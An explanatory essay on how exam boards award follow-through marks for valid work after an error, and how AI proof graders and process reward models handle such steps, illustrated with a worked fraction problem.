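SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) is unusually explicit that follow-through marks depend on difficulty. (SQA was Scotland's exam board until Qualifications Scotland replaced it.) A candidate who has misunderstood something fundamental early on can still earn marks later, but only for work about as difficult as the work in the marking scheme. Working that an error has made simpler is "eased" and earns nothing, even if it is correct. Markers use a cross-tick for correct work that earns a follow-through mark, and a double cross-tick for correct work that doesn't earn one because it is eased, irrelevant or insufficient.

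The solver who lost the 3x from the denominator had only x/7 = 2/5 to solve. They could get a mark from SQA for turning the information into an equation, but should get none for solving it.

Other boards set the threshold differently. The International Baccalaureate tells examiners to use their discretion and give fewer follow-through marks if the question becomes "much simpler". Under a later version of the instruction, in Exam Papers Practice's *Math AI HL P1 MS*, examiners should consider what each mark is for and how that applies to the simplified question. Pearson Edexcel's rule for misread questions covers only misreadings that don't "materially simplify" the question or change its character. In its example of a miscopied number, AQA checks that the slip hasn't made the question any easier.

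Taken literally, "any easier" is a much stricter test than "much simpler". An error that turns awkward decimals into whole numbers would fail the first test but probably pass the second. The boards also leave examiners to judge the change in difficulty, and none offers extra marks to a candidate whose error made the question harder.

### Impossible answers and missing working

The International Baccalaureate gives no marks for a final answer that cannot be right, even if the candidate carried an earlier error forward correctly. Examples include a probability of 1.2, a sine of 1.5, and a non-integer where the question requires an integer. The candidate keeps any method marks earned on the way.

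The College Board has a similar exception in physics. Under its *AP Physics C* (2019) scoring guidelines, examiners generally avoid a "double penalty", so a candidate who uses a wrong answer to part (a) correctly in part (b) will usually get full credit for part (b). But a candidate may lose credit for a later answer that they should easily have recognised as wrong, such as a speed greater than that of light. The College Board's *2002 AP Physics Scoring Guidelines* (2002) contains the general rule in almost the same words.

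Follow-through usually requires visible working, since a wrong number alone doesn't show how the candidate reached it. The International Baccalaureate's *Further mathematics Higher level Paper 2 Markscheme* (2018) required working for any follow-through mark. The board's 2019 rules make an exception for short questions where the only marks available are for the answer. The examiner can give those marks without seeing working if the answer fits the candidate's earlier value.

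The boards trust a correct answer much more readily than a wrong one. At AQA, a student who writes only the correct answer normally gets full marks, including method marks, because the answer implies the method. For questions worth three or more marks, Pearson Edexcel expects enough working to show the method. SQA gives nothing for a bare correct answer unless the marking instructions for the question make an exception. In physics, Cambridge International has "compensatory" marks, which a learner can earn for an equation they never wrote down if their later working shows that they knew it. All of these rules favour candidates who write out their steps, because the examiner can find any mistake and see what they did afterwards.

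### Deductions and proofs

Unlike Scottish markers, who add marks up, Ireland's Leaving Certificate mathematics examiners used to deduct them. In the schemes of the 2000s, they deducted three marks for a "blunder" (a mathematical error or an omission), one for a "slip" in arithmetic, and one for a misreading that hadn't oversimplified the task. They penalised the same error only once in the same section of a question. A system like this needs no special credit for valid work after a mistake, because that work contains nothing to deduct marks for. It does need the same check on difficulty, because otherwise a candidate could lose only one mark for a misreading that made the question much easier.

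Olympiad markers give less credit than school examiners for reasoning that follows from an error. Each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad is worth seven points, and a marking scheme lists the partial results that earn some of them. The problems generally require a proof. If a proof depends on a false statement, the deductions from that statement usually earn nothing, unless they would also be useful in a correct proof. A school examiner can give a mark for correctly solving a linear equation, even if an earlier error made it the wrong equation, but an olympiad marker takes that skill for granted and gives marks for how much of the problem the contestant has solved.

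### Marking the fraction problem

In the fraction problem, the solver miscopied a number from the question, and most boards have separate rules for that mistake. Suppose the scheme gives one mark for each of the solver's four lines: M1 for the denominator, M1 for the equation, M1 for clearing the fractions and A1 for 14.

When a student miscopies a figure, AQA can still award method marks but not accuracy marks. In its example, a student correctly calculates 12.5, copies it as 15.2, writes 15.2 × 3/5 = 25.33 and goes on to find an angle. The student gets all three method marks and loses the accuracy mark. The multiplication is also wrong (15.2 × 3/5 is 9.12), but the student loses no further marks for this, because the method mark is for writing the right product. A second student calculates 30 and then uses 25 in the next line. AQA doesn't accept this as a misread, and the student gets no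 mark for that line.

The fraction solver's 3/5 looks like a genuine miscopy, and it doesn't make the equation any easier. AQA would give M1 M1 M1 A0, or three marks out of four.

At SQA, a candidate who makes a "transcription error" loses the next process mark, which here is most naturally the mark for the equation. SQA doesn't divide marks into method and accuracy, so a typical SQA scheme would let the solver earn the last two marks on follow-through, including one for 5.25. The solver would also get three out of four, but would lose a different mark. If the scheme gave the last mark only for 14, the solver would lose that too and get two. A candidate who miscopies an equation but then works with the intended one loses no marks, because SQA gives them the benefit of the doubt.

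The International Baccalaureate deducts one mark from the question for a misread and otherwise marks the work on follow-through, so the solver again gets three marks. The misread rule applies only to figures given in the question. If the solver had written 2/5 in step 2 and copied it as 3/5 in step 3, the board would treat that as an ordinary error, and the solver would lose the accuracy mark under the rule for errors within a part. AQA does not make this distinction, since the 12.5 in its example was the student's own result.

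Pearson Edexcel takes off two of the accuracy or B marks the candidate gained in the affected part. The fraction scheme has only one such mark, so the solver again scores three. In a longer question with several accuracy marks, the solver would lose two marks for the same slip.

| Rule | What the solver loses | Marks out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AQA | The accuracy mark | 3 |
| SQA | The equation mark, and the answer mark if it is only for 14 | 3 or 2 |
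| International Baccalaureate | One mark for the misread, and the answer mark if 5.25 is inappropriate | 3 or 2 |
| Pearson Edexcel | The accuracy mark | 3 |
| First-error rule | Every mark from the equation onwards | 1 |

The gap between the boards and the first-error rule comes from the two lines of valid work after the slip. If the solver had copied 2/5 correctly, reached 5x = 6x − 14 and then written x = 12, they would get three marks from AQA and three under a first-error rule. Under a first-error rule, the solver would lose one mark for a single mistake at the end but three for a single mistake in step 2, whereas AQA would deduct one mark for either.

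Under the International Baccalaureate's rules, the total depends on whether 5.25 is an inappropriate value for a numerator. The question doesn't state that the numerator is an integer, and 8.75 is 7 less than 3 times 5.25, so the value meets every condition except the one the solver miscopied. An examiner could still argue that the word "fraction" requires an integer, because a fraction in school is usually one whole number over another. But 5.25/8.75 is a valid quotient. The numerator is surprising but possible, whereas a probability of 1.2 is impossible under any reading of the question. The solver should therefore probably keep the answer mark unless the scheme has a note against it.

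Boards have a procedure for answers that the mark scheme doesn't cover. Before marking begins, AQA's examiners each go through a number of students' scripts, then discuss any such answers and agree on how to mark them. An examiner who later meets an unexpected answer has to refer it to the lead examiner.

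## What follow-through marks measure

The boards' rules suggest an argument for giving marks to valid work after an error. It has three premises:

1. Marks should estimate a candidate's skill.
2. A valid later step shows the same skill whatever number went into it.
3. Refusing to credit that step charges the candidate several times for one slip.

If all three premises are true, valid work after an error should earn marks. The third premise is the strongest. The first fails for exams that have another purpose, and the second is more convincing for calculations than for proofs.

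### Skill, or results that people can rely on

Some exams are meant to certify that other people can use a candidate's results. Follow-through marks can conflict with that aim, as Pearson and Penna (2023), who teach surveying at Newcastle University, argue in *Automated marking of longer computational questions in engineering subjects*. If a question asks whether a building is structurally sound, a student with full follow-through credit could get nearly full marks for a catastrophically wrong answer. Pearson and Penna accept full credit where the aim is to demonstrate a method, but doubt that it suits engineering, where students can often check their answers.

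One study compared five levels of follow-through credit on an assessment taken by 57 undergraduates. The assessment had two equally weighted questions on spirit levelling, a way of measuring differences in height. In the first, students filled in 30 boxes in a table, most of which depended on earlier ones. The second asked whether a levelling instrument was correctly adjusted, and three of its four parts formed a chain. The researchers calculated each student's mark with follow-through credit set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the normal marks. At 25%, a four-mark part that was wrong only because of an earlier answer earned one mark.

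Pearson and Penna then tested whether each set of marks fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve. The marks fitted at 0%, 25% and 50%, with means between 60% and 63%. They didn't fit at 75% and 100% because they bunched towards the top, with means of about 65%. The researchers ruled out 0% because it didn't distinguish students who had made one early mistake from those who had made several. They recommended 25% or 50%, and chose 25% for this assessment and later ones.

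The bell curve is a weak reason for that choice. Pearson and Penna defend it with overall marks from two surveying modules over ten years, which fitted a normal distribution in 19 cases out of 20. But a module mark combines many pieces of work, and such sums tend towards a bell curve even when the marks for the separate pieces don't. If most of a class can do levelling, their marks on a levelling test should bunch near the top. It would have been better to test which of the five versions best predicted how well students did in fieldwork or in a later exam.

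Their other two reasons are better. Giving no credit hides the difference between one mistake and several, and giving full credit ignores an engineer's duty to check. A rate of 25% is a harsh compromise. If ten one-mark boxes form a chain, and a student gets the first wrong but fills in the other nine correctly from it, the student gets 9 marks with full follow-through credit, 2.25 at the 25% rate and none without it.

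Vietnam's school-leaving exam discounts partly right work in a similar way. Some questions have four true-or-false statements, and a candidate who judges three correctly gets half the marks instead of three-quarters. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), which scored language models by these rules, interprets them as a refusal to give credit for knowledge that the institution can't rely on. The rule shows that an exam can deliberately give partly right work less than a proportional share of the marks, though it isn't about inherited errors, because the four statements don't form a chain.

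Premise 1 is therefore false for some exams, but that doesn't justify a first-error rule. If one engineer makes a mistake in the second line of a four-line calculation and another makes one in the fourth, nobody should use either answer, yet a first-error rule gives them different marks. An examiner who cares only about usable results should mark only the final answers. One who also cares about skill could award method marks and require a minimum number of fully correct answers for a pass.

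### What a valid step shows when its input is wrong

Premise 2 is plausible for routine calculation. Clearing the fractions in x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 takes the same algebra as it would if the right-hand side were 2/5. Correct working from a wrong number is in one respect better evidence of skill, because the candidate is less likely to have memorised or copied it. The premise fails when an error makes the later work easier, which is why boards restrict follow-through marks then.

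A more serious objection is that carrying on from a bad number can itself show a lack of skill. The standard check on a surveyor's levelling table is that the total of the backward readings minus the total of the forward readings should equal the last height minus the first. An arithmetic slip will usually make the two figures differ. A student who correctly fills in the rest of the table from a wrong entry has probably skipped the check or ignored its result.

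But that student has still shown that they can fill in the table. They haven't shown that they can check their work, which an examiner can mark separately. If the examiner withholds the marks for all nine later boxes, nobody can tell from the total whether the student could do the later work. Withholding them also punishes students who had no reason to suspect their wrong values, since a distance of 0.16 m, for example, looks as reasonable as one of 0.15 m.

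Premise 2 is harder to apply to proofs. A later step in a calculation is often a standard procedure that works on almost any number, but much of the skill in a proof lies in showing that a theorem applies to the objects defined earlier. If a contestant defines those objects wrongly but then uses the right theorem, they may have shown only that they knew which theorem to look for.

### One slip, counted several times

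Statistical models of exams usually assume that, among candidates of equal ability, success on one question is independent of success on another. Psychometricians call a breach of this assumption *local item dependence*. In *Scaling Performance Assessments* (1993), Wendy Yen listed among its causes chained questions, where candidates need one answer to get the next. Treating the marks for a chain as independent evidence exaggerates how much they reveal about a candidate.

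Suppose half of all candidates are careful and get each step right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and get each step right 60% of the time. A step counts as right here if it follows from the lines before it. One candidate slips in the second step of a four-step question and does the other three correctly. The probability that this candidate is one of the careful ones depends on how the examiner treats the last two steps:

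| Treatment of steps 3 and 4 | Likelihood if careful | Likelihood if careless | Chance that the candidate is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valid steps (follow-through) | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 46% |
| Unmarked | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 27% |
| Two more mistakes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 2% |

The 2% comes from counting one slip three times. A statistician can avoid this by treating the chain as a single item, or by excluding the last two steps, as in the second row. But no statistical correction can turn the 27% into 46%, because the difference comes from two steps that nobody marked.

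Across a whole exam, follow-through has a smaller advantage than these figures might suggest. On this question, careful candidates would average 3.6 marks with follow-through and careless ones 2.4. Under a first-error rule, they would average 3.1 and 1.3. The first-error rule widens the gap between the two averages, but it also makes each candidate's mark depend more on luck, because an early slip loses far more marks than a late one. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is about 1.5 with follow-through and 1.3 without it. To separate the groups equally well, an exam with a first-error rule would need about a third more questions.

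This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that a slip doesn't affect how well the candidate does on later steps. If both assumptions hold, it supports premise 3.

### The work of marking from a wrong value

Follow-through takes longer to mark by hand because the examiner has to work out what the later answers should be for each new wrong value. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an exam taken by several hundred students. The teaching assistants who marked it had instructions to re-check later calculations using each student's wrong value, and they typically gave full credit if the strategy from then on was correct.

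Software can recalculate at once if the question setter writes the later answers as formulas. For the fraction problem, the setter could ask first for the value of the fraction, k, and then for the numerator, x. Solving x/(3x − 7) = k gives x = 7k/(3k − 1). The software can then mark the numerator in three stages:

1. Compare the student's numerator with 14, which is the value for k = 2/5.
2. If it doesn't match, put the student's own k into the formula. A student who entered 3/5 should have reached 5.25.
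3. If the numerator matches this new value, award follow-through credit at the rate the setter has chosen.

The setter also has to plan for awkward entries. If a student enters 1/3 for k, the formula divides by zero, so the software has no expected numerator to mark against.

This kind of software receives only what students type into the boxes, so the setter has to split the question into parts. Splitting can change what the question tests. *How can we emulate human marking of students' working*, a review of research on computer marking in mathematics, notes that the parts may force students to use a method they wouldn't have chosen, show them how to begin, or distract them from the whole problem. One alternative is to let students try the question again for fewer marks.

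Pearson and Penna ran into the same difficulty in four other assessments. In two with no intermediate steps, marks clustered near zero and near 100%. One with nine steps had a mean of 87%, and the researchers concluded that the steps had given students too much guidance. A version with three steps had a mean of 64%, with more marks in the middle of the range. The assessments covered different topics and different groups of students, so the number of steps may not explain all the difference. The researchers recommend three or four steps for questions like theirs.

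Follow-through could also make markers less consistent, because they have to work out which value the candidate used, whether the later steps are valid, and whether the error made those steps easier. Under a first-error rule, they only have to find the first mistake, but disagreements about it can change the mark more. If two markers disagree about whether the second of four one-mark steps is acceptable, but agree that the others are valid, their marks will differ by one with follow-through and by three under a first-error rule.

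Human markers can agree closely when they share a detailed rubric. For *RealMath-Eval*, a second expert re-marked 50 school students' answers, gave the same mark as the first in 82% of cases and never differed by two marks or more. Agreement on olympiad proofs is lower. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts each gave 48 proofs a mark out of seven. Their marks were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one mark of each other for 85%. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts came within one mark of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them had marked.

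These figures are for whole solutions, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from follow-through. To measure that, researchers could have two groups of markers mark the same scripts, one with follow-through and one without.

### Where AI markers go wrong

AI markers are much better at marking correct work than at deciding how many marks flawed work should get. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave several models handwritten physics answers, some perfect and some with deliberate mistakes. Most models gave the perfect answers almost the same marks as a human did, but were much less accurate on the imperfect ones.

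In one imperfect answer, the student used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two plates, then calculated an electric field and an acceleration. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error, applied error carried forward and gave four marks out of five. The human marker gave one mark, deciding that the wrong distance invalidated both later results. Both markers had found the error, and the three-mark gap came from the rule each applied afterwards. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria. AQA lets candidates keep their method marks after genuinely miscopying a figure, so its examiners might well have given a mark closer to the model's.

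In *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by two or more on 64 answers. The largest group of these, 26 answers, involved disagreement about how severely to penalise an error, and the model had often given follow-through credit that the rubric didn't allow. The model's instructions had their own follow-through policy, which may have encouraged this.

The olympiad proofs show a clearer misuse of the rule. One flawed proof that Ospanov and colleagues gave to Gemini 3 Pro was about sharing out cupcakes. The proof defines links between people and single cupcakes, but the argument needs links to stretches of neighbouring cupcakes. It then uses Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions under which everyone in one group can have a different partner from another group. The human grade was 0 out of 7, while Gemini's average over 16 attempts was 5.25. Gemini gave no marks for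 the definition but full marks for the two later items in the marking scheme.

Gemini's justification for one of those decisions was that, despite the mistake in the setup, the proof later treats the pieces correctly as intervals. That isn't a reason to give follow-through credit, which requires the later step to follow from what the contestant wrote. This step follows from the definition the contestant should have written. Gemini had compared the later steps with the marking scheme and found them similar.

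A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, made a similar mistake on a flawed proof of the same problem. Its output stated that the later steps relied on a wrong definition, but it still gave them partial credit, and its grades averaged 5.62 out of 7. When it graded the whole proof without a marking scheme or model solution, its average was 0.75, much closer to the human grade of 0. Ospanov and colleagues explain that a marking scheme makes small models more likely to grade each item separately, while larger models trace an error through the proof. The Gemini example suggests that larger models don't always trace the error.

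Asking the model repeatedly didn't help, because it tended to make the same mistake each time. Gemini graded more accurately when it had to write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences. This method gave the cupcake proof 0, and across the benchmark it cut the model's average over-marking from about 1.4 marks to 0.3.

However, the human grades in this experiment aren't a neutral standard for follow-through. The researchers created the flawed proofs by planting errors worth a chosen number of marks, and they deliberately penalised errors in fundamental steps more heavily. Such an error typically lost marks on other items too. A model that gave generous follow-through credit would therefore look wrong, even where the later work was valid.

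AI markers also make the opposite mistake. Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader, a marker based on OpenAI's o3 model. It gave at least two marks too many to 10.8% of proofs and at least two too few to 12.2%. In some of its worst errors, the researchers found that it sometimes penalised a single flaw twice. The flaw would stop a proof from earning several of the marks in the scheme, and ProofGrader would then deduct more marks for a "major error", so a proof with substantial progress could end up with no marks. In another case, a mislabelled point in a geometry proof led ProofGrader to treat all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven, although the approach was valid.

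Question length explains little of this. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models' marking errors grew modestly with the number of marks available, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those errors. The paper suggests that long derivations make a marker assess several connected steps at once. Donaldson and colleagues found no clear relationship between a question's size and the error in its mark.

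A more detailed marking scheme might prevent some of these mistakes by specifying which marks a candidate can still earn after losing an earlier one, as AQA's notes on A1ft marks do. For the cupcake proof, the scheme could make the marks for Hall's theorem depend on a correct definition. For the geometry proof, it could require the marker to correct the label and carry on.

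## How process reward models label the steps after an error

When labelling the training data, the builder of a process reward model (PRM) has to decide how to treat valid steps that follow an error, whereas an examination board can instruct its markers when the scripts come in. The PRM learns to predict the training labels, so if they count these steps as wrong, it will tend to score such steps low.

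There are five main rules for labelling these steps:

- Stop at the first error. Annotators label every step up to and including the first mistake and leave the rest unlabelled.
- Mark everything after it wrong. The first mistake and all later steps count as wrong.
- Mark wrong until repaired. Steps after the mistake count as wrong until one of them corrects it.
- Mark by local validity. A step counts as right if it follows from the lines it uses.
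- Mark by rollouts. A language model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the step's label is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the right answer.

The first two are first-error rules. The table applies all five rules to the fraction problem, with the acknowledged correction as step 5. The rollout figures are made up and assume ten continuations from each step.

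| Step | Stop at first error | All wrong after it | Wrong until repaired | Local validity | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The denominator is 3x − 7 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 0.9 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 |
| 3. 5x = 9x − 21 | No label | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.2 |
| 4. x = 5.25 | No label | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.4 |
| 5. Step 2 should have had 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14 | No label | Wrong | Right | Right | 1.0 |

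Step 5 gives the right answer and says where the mistake was, but it still counts as wrong under the second rule.

A builder could also label each step by soundness. In this table, that would give the same labels as "wrong until repaired". The labels would differ if the solver remarked, before the repair, that x can't be 7/3. That remark is sound, but "wrong until repaired" would label it wrong.

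### Where the first-error rules came from

Marking every step after a mistake as wrong goes back at least to DeepMind's early work on process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training on answers with training on steps, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and picked out the first step with a "major mistake". The instructions defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before it correct, and that step and every later one incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, with only one annotator decision per solution.

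Each of these labels records whether all the steps *so far* are correct. The label "incorrect" is therefore accurate for step 5 of the fraction problem, because the solution contains a mistake by that point. It is misleading only if read as a judgment of step 5 alone.

Uesato and colleagues were particularly interested in bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, since checking the answer can't catch it. For each model, people checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers. Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, the lowest reported share of these solutions with a reasoning mistake was 12.4%. The share was 3.8% for the best process-based method and 5.5% for a model trained against a reward model that had learned only from answers.

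These figures are rough. The 12.4% is an average over raters. Counting only the errors that both raters found gives 2.1%, and counting any that either found gives 22.8%. The model with the 12.4% rate started from a prompt with five worked examples. Another answer-trained model, which started from fine-tuning on human-written solutions, had a rate of 3.7%, so seeing good reasoning early in training may matter as much as step labels do. The comparison also provides little evidence about follow-through credit, because the researchers never varied how they labelled the steps after the first mistake.

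A year later, Lightman and colleagues chose to stop labelling at the first mistake, for two reasons. The first was to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. The second reason was to limit the work of labelling. When there is no answer to check, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labelling up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution.

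Both are good reasons for the experiment, but neither is an argument that later steps deserve no credit. The researchers left out labels on later steps because they expected those labels to add information.

Their data set, PRM800K, has since become a standard source of training data for other PRMs. A PRM trained on it scores every step of a finished solution, including those after a mistake, but its training labels end at the first mistake. Its scores for steps 3 and 4 of the fraction problem therefore depend on how it generalises beyond those labels. That hardly matters to someone who multiplies the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, but anyone who adds them is relying on scores for later steps that annotators' labels did not constrain.

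The labels in PRM800K also reflect whether a step is a good idea. A positive label means that the step is "correct and reasonable". Annotators could use the neutral label for a step that was valid but a poor idea, and the researchers waited until they tested the PRM to decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd avoids them by using rollouts, which need only a known final answer, so no one has to read the step.

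The result estimates what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. For a partial solution x₁…xₜ and a model μ that writes the continuations, the value is

V(x₁…xₜ) = Pr(the final answer is right | x₁…xₜ, μ writes the rest)

So a rollout label measures how likely a particular model is to reach the correct answer from a partial solution. In the table, steps 3 and 4 are both inherited errors, but step 4 has the higher label because a fractional numerator might prompt the model to look back at the question. The same steps 2, 3 and 4 would get labels near zero from a model that never rechecks its work, and might get 0.9 from one that nearly always does.

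Ten rollouts are also a small sample. If the true chance of success is 30%, the success rate over ten rollouts has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 could easily be noise. A rollout that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning also counts as a success.

Some builders use a cut-off to turn the shares into yes-or-no labels. If a step counts as right when at least half its rollouts succeed, the labels in the table match "wrong until repaired". If one success is enough, all five steps count as right, including the one that miscopies the fraction.

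*The Weakest Link Tells It All* criticises rollout labels because a step's score depends on what comes after it, which makes the actual error hard to locate. In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that PRMs in general measure only whether a step could lead to a right answer. That is true of PRMs trained on rollouts, but PRM800K's labels come from people who judged the steps themselves.

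The difference affects how step scores should be combined. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong et al., 2024) compared several ways of combining them to weight candidate answers. With a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, multiplying the scores worked badly. Each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds, so multiplying them counts the same risk again at every step and favours short solutions. Using only the last score worked better. With a PRM trained on PRM800K, taking the lowest score worked best, and multiplying did almost as well.

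### The case against crediting later steps

One of the three main arguments from builders who refuse follow-through credit on principle is that the correctness of later steps is unclear. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark only the earliest error in each of 3,400 solutions, explaining that the correctness of the steps after it may be "ambiguous or debatable". In their example, a solver calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value.

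As with step 3 of the fraction problem, though, nothing about these steps is unclear once validity and soundness have separate labels.

Even with two labels, some later steps are ambiguous. The text may not show whether a step relies on the wrong line or on the question, or a step may apply a theorem to a badly defined object. Finding the first error can be ambiguous too. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and added up to two more whenever the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, largely because no three annotators agreed. Among the olympiad-level solutions from Omni-MATH that they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of those with errors, compared with 80.1% of those without. If expert disagreement were a reason to leave later steps unlabelled, it would also be a reason to leave out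 many first-error labels.

Pandit and colleagues argue instead from the standards of competition mathematics, where a solution must be entirely correct to receive full points. They had experts label 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They explicitly rejected "Error Carried Forward" and counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake or derived from one.

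That is a good reason to deny full points to a solution with a mistake in it, but it doesn't settle how to label the individual steps, and olympiad markers do give points for partial progress. Still, the rule suits the benchmark, which is meant to test whether a model can tell when a proof fails. A lemma derived from a false claim is unproven, and a checker that approved it would mislead anyone who wanted to use it.

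The rule in Hard2Verify is also narrower than a first-error rule. Taken literally, it had the experts label soundness, marking as wrong only the steps that derive from a mistake, so a later step that doesn't use the mistake can still count as correct.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids the question of how to label later steps by labelling prefixes, each of which runs from the start of the solution to a given step. A prefix gets 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Adding steps can't remove an earlier error, so the labels can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In the uncorrected fraction problem, they would be 0, 1, 1, 1. The label for the whole solution is the largest of the prefix labels, so a single error is enough to make it 1.

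This definition makes it possible to train a PRM from final answers alone. The PRM gives each prefix t a probability pₜ of containing an error, and the method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes with a higher pₜ get more weight. When the constant α is close to zero, the prediction p̂ is close to the largest pₜ, and when α is very large, it is close to the average. Training compares p̂ with whether the final answer was wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports that taking the largest pₜ failed. The PRM learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last step, because the last prefix contains the whole solution, which is enough to predict the outcome. The weighted sum keeps some of the training signal on every prefix.

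Prefix labels are well defined, but they record whether the solution has gone wrong so far, not whether the latest step is sound. They also work poorly for solutions that correct themselves. The fraction solution that ends in an acknowledged correction has the right answer, so the training label for the whole solution would be "no error", even though its second prefix contains one. The paper's main analysis assumes that solutions don't correct themselves, and the paper treats reflection and backtracking separately.

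Feng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to define a correct step formally. Their two axioms are that a solution's final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. A step is therefore correct if at least one solution containing it and the steps before it reaches the right answer. The acknowledged correction is such a solution, so step 2 counts as correct despite the miscopied 3/5. The axioms hold only if solvers never repair a mistake and never reach the right answer by luck.

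They treat every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, but note that this is a matter of "inductive bias" and doesn't change a solution's score in the ideal case. If a perfect PRM gives step 2 a score of 0, both the product and the minimum of the step scores are 0, whatever steps 3 and 4 get. If PRMs reliably caught the first mistake, whether to give follow-through credit would therefore hardly matter for ranking finished solutions by either measure.

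### Builders who treat later steps separately

Some builders of process reward models (PRMs) don't label every step after an error as wrong. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a PRM that checks instructions for biology experiments. They used language models to introduce errors into correct protocols, such as an unsuitable material or a wrong temperature. They didn't automatically label the unchanged steps after an error as wrong.

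This makes sense partly because a protocol consists of instructions. If a protocol says to spin a sample at the wrong speed and then keep the liquid on top, the second instruction may still be right. An equation such as 5x = 9x − 21 is an assertion, so an earlier mistake can make it false. But instructions can also depend on each other, and the researchers classify steps that need an unavailable object or condition as "state" errors. These were the hardest errors for the PRM to find. It identified about 49% of them, with 77% precision.

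The convention is also convenient, but it limits what the labels can show, as does the decision to stop at the first error in PRM800K. Shao and colleagues say that their labels mark designated violations and don't list every downstream consequence. The error may therefore ruin a later step that is marked correct, because no one was asked to assess that step.

*AudioProcessBench* treats restating an error more leniently than building on it. If a solver wrote "so the fraction is 3/5, and we need x" after step 2, that line could count as correct, while step 3 would be wrong. The annotator instructions also let a step count as correct if it retracts or abandons the earlier error, so the labeling rule comes close to "wrong until repaired".

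When a step is wrong only because of an earlier error, annotators give it the earlier error's type. For example, a conclusion that depends on a dog bark that isn't in the recording counts as an error about which sounds exist, not as a reasoning error. Unlike a plain "wrong" label, this lets a developer see that the model misheard the recording and then reasoned normally. It doesn't show how many times the model misheard, because two steps with the same error type could be two separate mistakes or one mistake and its consequence.

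Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, went further and trained a model, PathFinder-PRM, to give each step separate labels. It works in two passes:

1. It predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation or an invalid implication, and whether it contains a consistency error, meaning a conflict with the question, earlier steps or established constraints.
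2. It takes those two predictions as input and scores the step for being both free of errors and a good move towards the solution.

Step 2 of the fraction problem should pass the mathematical check and fail the consistency check, because it conflicts with the question. Step 3 should also pass the mathematical check, but it could pass or fail the consistency check, since it agrees with step 2 and conflicts with the question. The two labels therefore don't correspond to validity and soundness, and the earlier ambiguity remains because "consistency" can mean agreement with the previous steps or with the question.

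PathFinder-PRM also couldn't learn from most of its training data how to treat valid work after a mistake. About 345,000 of the 400,000 training samples come from PRM800K, where the labels stop at the first mistake. A language model added the type of error to steps that people had marked wrong.

On PRMBench, it scored 67.7 overall. A version that didn't separate mathematical from consistency errors scored 67.3, and one that gave the final score without first predicting errors got 64.9. Most of the benefit seems to have come from looking for errors first, and very little from sorting them into two kinds. This is weak evidence about separating native from inherited errors, which Pala and colleagues didn't try.

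### What a single label leaves out

Suppose a second solver also writes 3/5 in step 2, then forgets to multiply the 7 and writes 5x = 9x − 7, and finally solves this as x = 7 instead of x = 1.75. This solver has made three native errors, while the first made one. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, both solutions are labeled right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Judging each step by local validity distinguishes them, because only the first solver's last two steps count as right.

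Under a first-error rule, the position of the first mistake determines every label. A ten-step solution can therefore be labelled in only 11 ways, one for each possible position and one for a solution with no mistakes. If each step were labelled separately as valid or invalid, there would be 1,024 ways. Some of the extra information would be noise, but some would show which skills the solver has.

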